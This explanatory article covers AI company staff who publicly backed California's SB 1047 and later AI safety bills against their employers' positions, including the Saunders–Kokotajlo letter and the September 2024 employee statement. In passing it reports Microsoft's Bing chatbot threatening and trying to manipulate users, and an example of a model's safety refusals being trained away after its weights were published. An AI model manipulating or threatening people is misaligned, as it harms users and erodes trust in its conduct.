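# AI company employees who publicly supported AI safety bills against their employers' positions

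## Who the employees are and what it means to back a bill against an employer

Since 2024, current and former employees of the largest artificial intelligence companies have publicly supported AI safety bills, often while the companies were asking lawmakers to reject or rewrite them. The first large case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing and liability for the most expensive AI models, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Later cases involved bills in California, New York and, by 2026, Congress, where one proposal would ban superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities.

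Most of the employees come from four companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook. All four are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. An insider here is any current or former employee of a frontier developer, whether a research scientist or a company lawyer.

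### What insiders know that lawmakers do not

Legislators mostly learn what an AI model can do after its release, or from whatever the developer chooses to publish. In June 2024, thirteen insiders wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the abilities of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of different risks, and have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments.

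The signers were asking for more freedom to speak, so they had a reason to stress how much they knew. But one company, Anthropic (2024), conceded much the same point in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. It wrote that many developers have detailed plans for managing catastrophic risks, but that nobody outside a company, including legislators, can check whether it follows its plan or what its tests found. A month earlier, Anthropic had cited the same gap in knowledge to argue against a new state regulator, saying the regulator's staff would lack firsthand experience of building such models.

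Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described an incident that the public would be unlikely to learn about except from an insider. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, he said that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of safety procedure.

However, an engineer who runs safety tests may know exactly how a model performed but have no special insight into how a court would read a liability clause or what compliance would cost a startup. Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about such legal and cost questions. An insider's signature is therefore better evidence that a risk is real, or that a test is feasible, than that a particular bill is well drafted.

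### How a company takes a position

Companies state their positions mainly by letter, and the addressee depends on how far the bill has moved through the legislative process. OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, and copied the governor and the members of the Assembly. Anthropic wrote first to a committee chair and later to the governor. (In California, the "author" is the legislator who introduces a bill, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill.) The subject line usually states the company's position. A model letter from APA California (2021), an association of urban planners, lists five possible positions: support, support if amended, neutral if amended, oppose unless amended, and oppose.

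Lobbyists and policy staff also talk to legislators' offices directly, which leaves far less on the public record than a letter does. OpenAI's letter thanked Wiener for several months of such contact.

Trade associations give companies a third way to oppose a bill, without signing anything themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members to vote no on SB 1047. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto it. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 19 registered outright opponents of the bill. The list included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, but none of the four frontier developers. By August, CalMatters (2024) was reporting that Google, Meta and OpenAI themselves opposed the bill.

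The employer position is what a company itself has formally told lawmakers about a bill. It takes one of four forms.

- **Oppose.** OpenAI (2024) took this position on SB 1047 on 21 August, on the ground that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, "rather than a patchwork of state laws".
- **Support if amended.** Anthropic (2024) chose this label on 23 July. It promised support if legislators made all of its changes, which included dropping a planned state agency and letting companies decide what went into their own safety plans. With only some of them, it "may or may not" support the bill. Until the changes come, this position amounts to a polite no.
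- **Support.** Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the narrower California bill that followed SB 1047, on 8 September 2025.
- **No stated position.** OpenAI had registered none on SB 1047 when the committee drew up its list in June 2024.

Employers' positions also change. In its August letter, Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its costs, but that it was "not certain of this". This was more favorable than its earlier position of support if amended, but it was not an endorsement. An employee's signature therefore has to be compared with the employer's position on the date the employee signed.

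### Where a letter can matter

A California bill starts in one house of the legislature, where committees examine and amend it before the full house votes. It then goes through the same process in the other house. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center describes overrides as extremely rare.

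Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate amended the bill five times and the Assembly amended it five more, the last on 22 August. Outside letters had the best chance of changing the text during those months.

The first place a supporter's name can appear is the committee analysis, a staff paper that members read before a hearing. One California State Assembly committee's *Letter of Support or Opposition Rules* guarantees a mention only if the letter, whether from an organisation or an individual, arrives by noon on the Friday of the week before the hearing. Practice differs between committees. One California State Senate committee's *Letters of Support and Opposition* allows only a plain "support" or "oppose" on the list, so a company that wants amendments may not appear. It also requires individuals to give their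 full name and home address, which excludes anonymous employees.

The June 2024 committee analysis of SB 1047 opens with three paragraphs from *A Right to Warn*, although that letter mentions no legislation. The committee also recommended wider protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. LAist reported that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped to add the protections because insiders reported that non-disclosure agreements were keeping them from speaking out.

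A bill's text can also change in the appropriations committees, which consider what the bill would cost. Anthropic sent its July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, and in August it noted that legislators had adopted many of its amendments but left out many others. By the floor vote, the wording is nearly final, and people write letters to argue for a yes or a no.

After that, the governor generally has 12 days to decide, or 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session, according to the California Globe. The text can no longer change, so each side can only try to persuade the governor. The Chamber sent its veto request during this period, on 6 September 2024, and AI company staff issued a statement supporting the bill three days later.

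A federal bill goes through similar stages but can fail at more points. A member of the House or Senate introduces it, others join as cosponsors, and it goes to a committee whose chair decides whether to take it up. Most bills get no further. Those that do need a majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority cannot force an end to debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. Congress has no routine equivalent of California's lists of supporters and opponents. A letter from employees can help the sponsor recruit cosponsors, and a committee member can place it in the record of a hearing. If the bill never gets a hearing, the letter serves mostly as publicity.

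Federal bills also matter to the state cases because a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 to do this for AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft from that September that would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Preemption could cancel a state law that insiders had worked for. Whether that would weaken safety rules depends on what Congress put in place of the state law.

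An employee can support a bill by donating, up to a legal limit, to the election campaign of the politician who wrote it. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress, but they may give to super PACs. These are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

### What public support for a bill is not

Publicly supporting a bill is different from whistleblowing, though the two are easily confused. A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger at work. Someone who signs a letter for a bill states an opinion about what the law should be, and need not reveal anything. Kokotajlo did both: he made allegations about OpenAI's conduct, and he supported SB 1047. In August 2024, former OpenAI employees called themselves whistleblowers in the heading of a letter about the bill to Newsom and the leaders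 of both houses, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). The distinction matters legally because ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers reports of illegal activity, and an opinion on a bill is not such a report.

Backing a bill is also different from refusing to work. Employees who sign a letter about a bill normally keep doing their jobs, unlike an engineer who refuses to train a model for some purpose. The industry's largest threat to withhold labour was unrelated to legislation. In November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees said they would leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive.

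Employees also protest against their companies' contracts. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the US military over how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Management can settle a disagreement about customers by itself, but a bill would bind every developer it covers, including competitors. An employee can therefore support a bill without accusing their employer of anything.

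### Who counts as dissenting

News reports tend to give a single total. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 "current and former employees" of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the September statement. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many of them were contradicting their own employer.

Current employees risk their salary, a promotion and often unvested shares. Economists call such support a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because the speaker could lose something by making it. Former employees usually risk less, but they can still have a lot to lose. According to a Vox investigation that LAist cites, until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff either sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. The company later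 dropped the terms. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, quickly in this field, and some left because they already disagreed with the company about safety.

*A Right to Warn* had thirteen signers, and the current employees among them were less likely to give their names than the former employees. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Six of the eight former employees gave theirs.

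A dissenting signer is a current employee who publicly supports a bill that their employer formally opposes. An OpenAI researcher who signed for SB 1047 in September 2024 meets that definition, but a former OpenAI researcher who signed does not. Rob Keele, then head of legal at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, does not meet it either. Axios found his name on the list, but Musk had also publicly supported the bill. Anthropic employees who signed went further than the company's cautious August letter, but they were not opposing their employer. Jan Leike, whom Axios listed as a former OpenAI team leader, had moved to Anthropic that May, so he was both a former employee of a company that opposed the bill and a current employee of one that did not.

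## SB 1047 and the two former OpenAI employees who answered their old company, August 2024

On 21 August 2024, a week before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener that it opposed his bill. The next day two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that the company's complaints "don't seem in good faith". Both had resigned months earlier, so they were not opposing a current employer. How sound their argument is depends partly on what the bill, which had been heavily amended by then, would have required companies to do.

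### What the final bill required

Few companies would have had to comply with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to any "covered model", which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

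The rules concerned "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

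Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies the developer controlled.

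Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance.

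The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

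Employees could go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the safety rules. They could also report a model they believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which went further than ordinary whistleblower law. Developers could not block or punish these reports, and they had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

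### What the August amendments removed

The bill had been considerably stricter until 15 August, when it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, and he described the changes favorably, but his list matches the final text.

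The largest deletion was the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator. Some of its duties went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. Legislators also removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements, which startup founders had said could send developers to jail. The state could now seek fines only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas before a violation alone was enough. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe.

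Other changes added duties. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the regulator.

Many of the deletions matched requests Anthropic had made in its letter of 23 July, but the final text did not meet all of them.

| Anthropic's request in July | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some duties |
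| Stop most enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly: limits on fines, but court orders still possible |
| Count the quality of a safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the company's own protocol | No |
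| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | No |

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed. It still worried most that the attorney general could ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before anyone had suffered harm. It also objected to the 72-hour deadline and to whistleblower protections that it called "overly expansive" and open to abuse. But it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint. Anthropic had earlier refused to support the bill and now cautiously favored it.

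OpenAI's letter of the same day came from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He said states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thin. He also argued that a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China, while SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Kwon saw a role for states on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

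Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's answer that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. In his letter, Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but only to say that the federal government should do that work. He did not identify a test, deadline or penalty that OpenAI could not accept.

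Meta had been more specific in a June letter. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on companies that release models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a direct interest because it lets anyone download and modify its Llama models. In a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Markup's article appeared on 12 August, so both letters predate the bill's largest amendments.

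Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill on 26 August. He posted on X that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it (Fortune, 2024). His post was a statement by the company's owner, not a company letter to lawmakers.

### The letter of 22 August, claim by claim

Saunders had been a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Kokotajlo had worked on governance there from 2022 until April 2024. They wrote that they had joined to make the company's systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. They supported SB 1047 because it would make companies publish their protocols, protect whistleblowers, and allow for consequences if companies misled the public and harm resulted.

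According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. They quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". The quote comes from an email Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, which Musk's lawyers later filed in court. It is weak evidence of what the company had promised by 2024.

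Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 is better evidence, because in it he suggested a federal agency that would license the most capable models, a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. But he was asking for federal law, as OpenAI did in its 2024 letter, so he had not reversed his position on whether governments should regulate AI. The two former employees could fairly say that OpenAI asked for strong rules in Congress, where none were close to passing, and opposed a milder bill that was close to passing in California.

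**Companies leaving California.** The letter called fears of an exodus "contrived" and said OpenAI had made the same prediction about the European Union's AI Act. According to news stories linked in the letter, Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In remarks to startup founders quoted by The Markup, Wiener said tech companies had warned that everyone would leave California if it passed its 2018 privacy law, and that this "did not happen."

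Saunders and Kokotajlo also pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. A company that moved its engineers to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. This is a good answer to Kwon's prediction that talent would leave.

It is a weaker answer to another warning Kwon quoted, from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might "simply not release models in California". In her letter, which the House Science Committee (2024) published, Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had recently withheld its advanced multimodal models from Europe because of the rules there. So relocation was unlikely, but it was reasonable to expect that some products would be delayed or withheld.

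The two former employees wrote that Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial, whereas OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". The record supports this contrast in method, since Anthropic proposed detailed amendments and reassessed the bill after legislators adopted some of them, while OpenAI's letter proposed none.

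Saunders and Kokotajlo made Anthropic sound surer than it was. Their letter quoted it as saying that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". Anthropic had written "likely presents", and had added that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs. Anthropic had also lobbied to narrow the whistleblower protections, which mattered especially to Kokotajlo. About this, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote only that they "disagree with some changes that Anthropic requested".

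The two former employees argued in their letter that developers, including OpenAI, had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This is correct for the central requirement. Anthropic noted in July that 16 companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and that SB 1047's protocols were similar in spirit to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

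SB 1047's annual outside audits, 72-hour incident reports and fines went beyond writing and publishing a plan. Saunders and Kokotajlo said the main difference was accountability. That is a fair summary, but accountability also covers most of what would worry a company's lawyers.

Kokotajlo explained why the overlap mattered to him in an interview with Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that as of 2022, the plan at OpenAI and across the industry had been to study the risks, get companies to make voluntary commitments, and then use these as a template for legislation. He called OpenAI's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. This part of the argument draws most on his experience as an insider, since outsiders who read the commitments could not know what staff had expected them to lead to.

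The letter gave several reasons to doubt OpenAI's conduct. One was the company's exit agreements, which it had dropped by then. The other reasons vary in strength.

- *The India deployment.* The letter stated that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India", in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures. It left out that Microsoft had done the deploying. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in June that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a *New York Times* article, and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model.
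- *The Bing chatbot.* In February 2023 a Microsoft chatbot built on OpenAI's technology threatened users and tried to manipulate them. Journalists published the conversations at the time, and nobody seriously disputes them.
- *Security.* A hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the company did not tell the public. The letter also said OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Its source was an interview with that colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI has denied that the concerns led to the dismissal.
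- *Departures.* Prominent safety researchers had left, among them two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Jan Leike, on resigning, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI remained, though he could not speak for why each had gone. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee in September that the leaders of the team working on controlling superhuman AI, and many of its researchers, had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

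OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had also set up a new safety committee and added Zico Kolter, a specialist in AI security, to its board.

The incidents make a decent case that OpenAI did not always follow its own procedures and had trouble keeping its safety staff, but they are a weaker argument for SB 1047 in particular. Kokotajlo told The Markup that the bill would have prevented the India deployment or led an employee to report it promptly. That seems doubtful, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the release rules would not have applied. The whistleblower section did cover smaller models, but only those posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and few people would say an early GPT-4 posed one. Saunders and Kokotajlo partly anticipated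 this objection. They conceded that the incidents had caused no catastrophe, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

The press had already reported all of these incidents, and the letter linked to the coverage. The two former employees added their judgment, as people who had worked at OpenAI, that the episodes fitted a pattern. Both had left before August, so they had no comparable inside knowledge of how the company decided to oppose the bill. Their statement that OpenAI "knows as much" about the weakness of federal proposals was therefore an inference about motive.

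### OpenAI's reply and the argument for federal rules

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider, "We strongly disagree with the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047," and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. The complaint has some basis, because anyone who read only Saunders and Kokotajlo would think that OpenAI opposed all regulation, when Kwon had written that the company wanted federal regulation and had endorsed bills in Congress. But the reply did not address the safety incidents, and it left open whether Kwon's argument for federal rules answers their other criticisms.

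The argument for federal regulation has real strengths. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons that California lacks, and AI models cross state lines as soon as someone puts them online. Even Anthropic agreed that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but it doubted Congress would act in time.

None of the three federal bills that OpenAI supported in place of SB 1047 would make a developer test a model before release or publish a safety plan. By OpenAI's own description, one would give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to computing resources for research, and the third would fund AI education. President Biden's executive order, which Kwon also cited, required companies to report test results for the largest models but did not stop them from releasing a model that failed. An executive order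 is also easy to undo. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal this one, as The Markup noted, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Congress had "explicitly said" it would not pass meaningful AI regulation. This overstated their source, a news story about Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. But their forecast was sound. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on acting before the November elections, and in 2026 both chambers were still working on drafts.

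They also noted that Congress could override a Californian law at any time. The bill itself would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". It also required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies, and it exempted work for the federal government where state and federal rules strictly conflicted. This answers much of the worry about a patchwork of state and federal rules, but it does not help if several states pass different laws while Congress does nothing.

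The federal argument is a serious one about who should regulate AI in the long run. But it is not a reason to prefer no binding rules in the meantime over California's, which was the choice the legislature faced. Kwon could have argued that SB 1047 was worse than nothing. Others did argue that, and in more detail.

### The best objections from outside the companies

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the fullest version. She represented part of Silicon Valley, but she was not a reflexive ally of the industry against state law. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Assembly speaker after the August amendments, recalled that they had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption despite intense opposition. (Anna Eshoo was another Democratic member of Congress from the area.)

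Their main objection was that the science was not ready. There were no agreed tests for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a developer could not know whether it had complied. Meta had made a similar point in June. The switch to "reasonable care" eased the problem, but a court would still have to decide what care was reasonable in a field with few settled practices. Anthropic accepted that the science was immature but favored letting companies write their own plans and comparing those plans if something went wrong. How workable this seems depends largely on how much one trusts courts to judge technical work after a disaster.

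Open models raised a harder problem, because a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall them or stop a stranger from training the safeguards away. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned of a "kill switch" that would make programmers afraid to build on models that someone might delete, according to CalChamber (2024). The final text does not support that fear, since the duty to shut down models did not cover copies outside the developer's control. But the developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaply modified versions of its model, so a cautious company might decide not to publish at all. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that this would hurt small firms and strengthen the largest ones. Mozilla, writing to Wiener with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, shared the bill's aim of reducing risk but considered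 open-source software one of the clearest ways to do it.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open models. This suggests that other causes mattered more, though it does not prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

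Some critics thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter saying that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish the person who commits an attack, as it does when a terrorist plans one on a laptop. Anthropic had discussed the same example in July, writing that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, but a developer can train a model to refuse. Lofgren and Eshoo had a more practical alternative for weapons, which was to control the physical tools needed to make them. A California law could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous model in another state, and Californians could then download it.

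These are reasonable grounds for opposing SB 1047, and a person could hold all of them while taking catastrophic risk seriously. Lofgren and Eshoo, two of the bill's leading opponents in Congress, still supported its whistleblower protections, citing recent reports about OpenAI. Their position on those protections was closer to Saunders and Kokotajlo's than Anthropic's was.

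## The September 2024 statement by more than 110 AI company staff, and the veto

On 9 September 2024, more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement asking Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The legislature had passed the bill, and he had until the end of the month to decide. Thirty-seven of the signers then worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, which all opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

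### What the signers wrote

The statement was a few sentences long and appeared on a website called Call to Lead. The signers said they were writing in a personal capacity. Axios quoted the statement's two main claims. The first was that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second was that it is "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. The signers acknowledged that regulating an advanced technology involves uncertainty but thought the bill was a meaningful step forward.

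The signers' experience was most relevant to testing. Meta and Representative Lofgren had both argued that no agreed standards yet existed for the dangers the bill described, and employees of a frontier developer are well placed to dispute that. But the signers did not describe any test or what it had found. They may have been unable to, since companies usually keep such results confidential. Newsom therefore had only their word to weigh against Lofgren's. The signers also did not say whether a developer that had run every feasible test could be confident it had satisfied the law, which was the question that worried the companies' lawyers.

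The signers did not mention fines, startups, open models or whether Congress should act instead, although these subjects dominated the public argument. They also left out the whistleblower protections, which would have affected them more directly than anything else in the bill. A short text is easier to sign, and a researcher who disliked the audit rules could still have agreed with every sentence, so a signature is little evidence of the signer's views on specific provisions.

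Axios did not name an organiser or explain how anyone had verified the signers' employers. Verification matters most when people sign anonymously, as four OpenAI employees had done on *A Right to Warn* in June, because only the organisers can vouch for them.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were at least in contact with former OpenAI staff. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) offered journalists interviews with William Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu, though this does not show that the sponsors organised the statement.

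### How many signers were dissenting

The San Francisco Standard counted 113 signers, while Axios wrote "around 120" on the same day. Most likely, people were still adding their names and Axios rounded the total, perhaps from a figure it had received in advance. The difference matters little, because even if all seven extra signers worked for companies that opposed the bill, the number of dissenting signers would rise only from 37 to 44.

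By the day of the veto, the sponsors were citing "120+ employees at frontier AI companies". This omitted the word "former", which was more misleading than the difference between the two newspaper counts. The sponsors also listed Geoffrey Hinton among the academics who supported the bill, although he had signed the employees' statement too.

The Standard counted 37 dissenting signers, a third of the total: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 were former staff or worked at companies that had not opposed the bill. The best-known signers were all in this second group.

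- **Chris Olah** was a co-founder of Anthropic and still worked there. He went further than his employer, which had declined to take an explicit side on the final bill, as Fortune (2024) reported, but he did not contradict it.
- **Rob Keele** worked at xAI, whose owner supported the bill. Axios named him but left xAI out of its list of the signers' companies.
- **Geoffrey Hinton**, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google in 2023. He was a former employee of a company that opposed the bill.
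- **Jan Leike** was by then at Anthropic. Axios gave only his old job, which could lead a reader to count him as an OpenAI employee in revolt.

The dissenting signers were a very small part of each workforce. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees that September, according to press reports, and Meta reported 70,799 at the end of June. Google DeepMind had roughly 4,000, based on Time magazine's August report that the nearly 200 signers of an internal letter about military contracts were about 5% of its staff.

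| Company | Dissenting signers | Approximate staff | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 15 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Meta | 3 | 71,000 | 0.004% |

Meta's three signers look like an especially small share because most of its employees work on products such as Facebook and Instagram, not on training large models. A fairer comparison would compare them with only Meta's AI researchers.

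The signatories were too small a share of staff to show what any company's workforce thought, but the other 99% did not necessarily agree with management. Some employees may never have seen the statement, and others may have supported the bill without wanting their names in the newspapers. Many DeepMind employees worked in London and had no particular reason to follow a California bill. About ten times as many DeepMind employees had signed the internal letter on military contracts, so a letter's subject and the way it circulates can greatly affect the number of signatures.

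Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill and warned that it would be disastrous for open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who had both worked at Google, also opposed it. The 113 signatures show that some people inside the companies supported the bill, but not how opinion there was divided.

### A signer's reasons

One signer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explained his reasons at length in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*. He had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, where he worked with the team researching how to control superhuman AI. He noted that OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He therefore risked less than many former employees, which made his support weaker evidence of conviction than theirs, but he also had no shares whose value might have influenced his opinion.

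Aaronson thought the bill did "remarkably little", and he counted this in its favor. Since the requirements were so mild, he suspected that many opponents really feared that people worried about catastrophes would ask for stricter laws once they had won this one. He replied that this would be an argument against any AI regulation.

Like Saunders and Kokotajlo, he did not expect Congress to act soon, and he thought someone serious about the problem should take the improvement on offer.

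Aaronson also argued that the bill would help most if AI's dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond as they had to earlier technologies. It would hardly matter if AI suddenly escaped human control, he said, so people could support the bill without expecting that to happen. This may help explain why the statement attracted people with quite different views about the future of AI.

Aaronson discussed the bill's possible downsides for open models more candidly than the statement did. Nick Moran, a reader of the blog, objected that developers would have to guard against modifications they could not foresee, and that this in effect outlawed publishing the weights of the largest models. Aaronson replied with an example in which a company knows its model could help anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. A stranger then removes the refusals with a day's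 computing. If the threat of liability kept the company from publishing the weights, he wrote, that would be "the intended effect".

This position is coherent and close to what the bill's critics had said the law would do. It is impossible to tell from the statement whether the other signers shared it. Aaronson was an academic who had already left the company, so his reasons are weak evidence of what the 37 dissenting signers thought.

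Daniel Kokotajlo had given a more general reason in August. According to The Markup (2024), he believed that AI could contribute to human extinction and that the employees developing it were best placed to guard against this. On that view, insiders have a duty to speak even when they must keep their evidence confidential.

### How the companies responded

Axios' report on the statement included no response from any of the companies, only OpenAI's earlier objection that the bill would slow innovation. The companies had little to gain from arguing publicly with a few dozen of their staff, and they had already told Newsom what they wanted.

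After the veto, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told The Verge that the company joined "many small and larger developers in thanking Governor Newsom". Three weeks earlier, nineteen DeepMind employees had publicly asked him to sign the bill. The part of Crider's statement that thanked him did not mention them.

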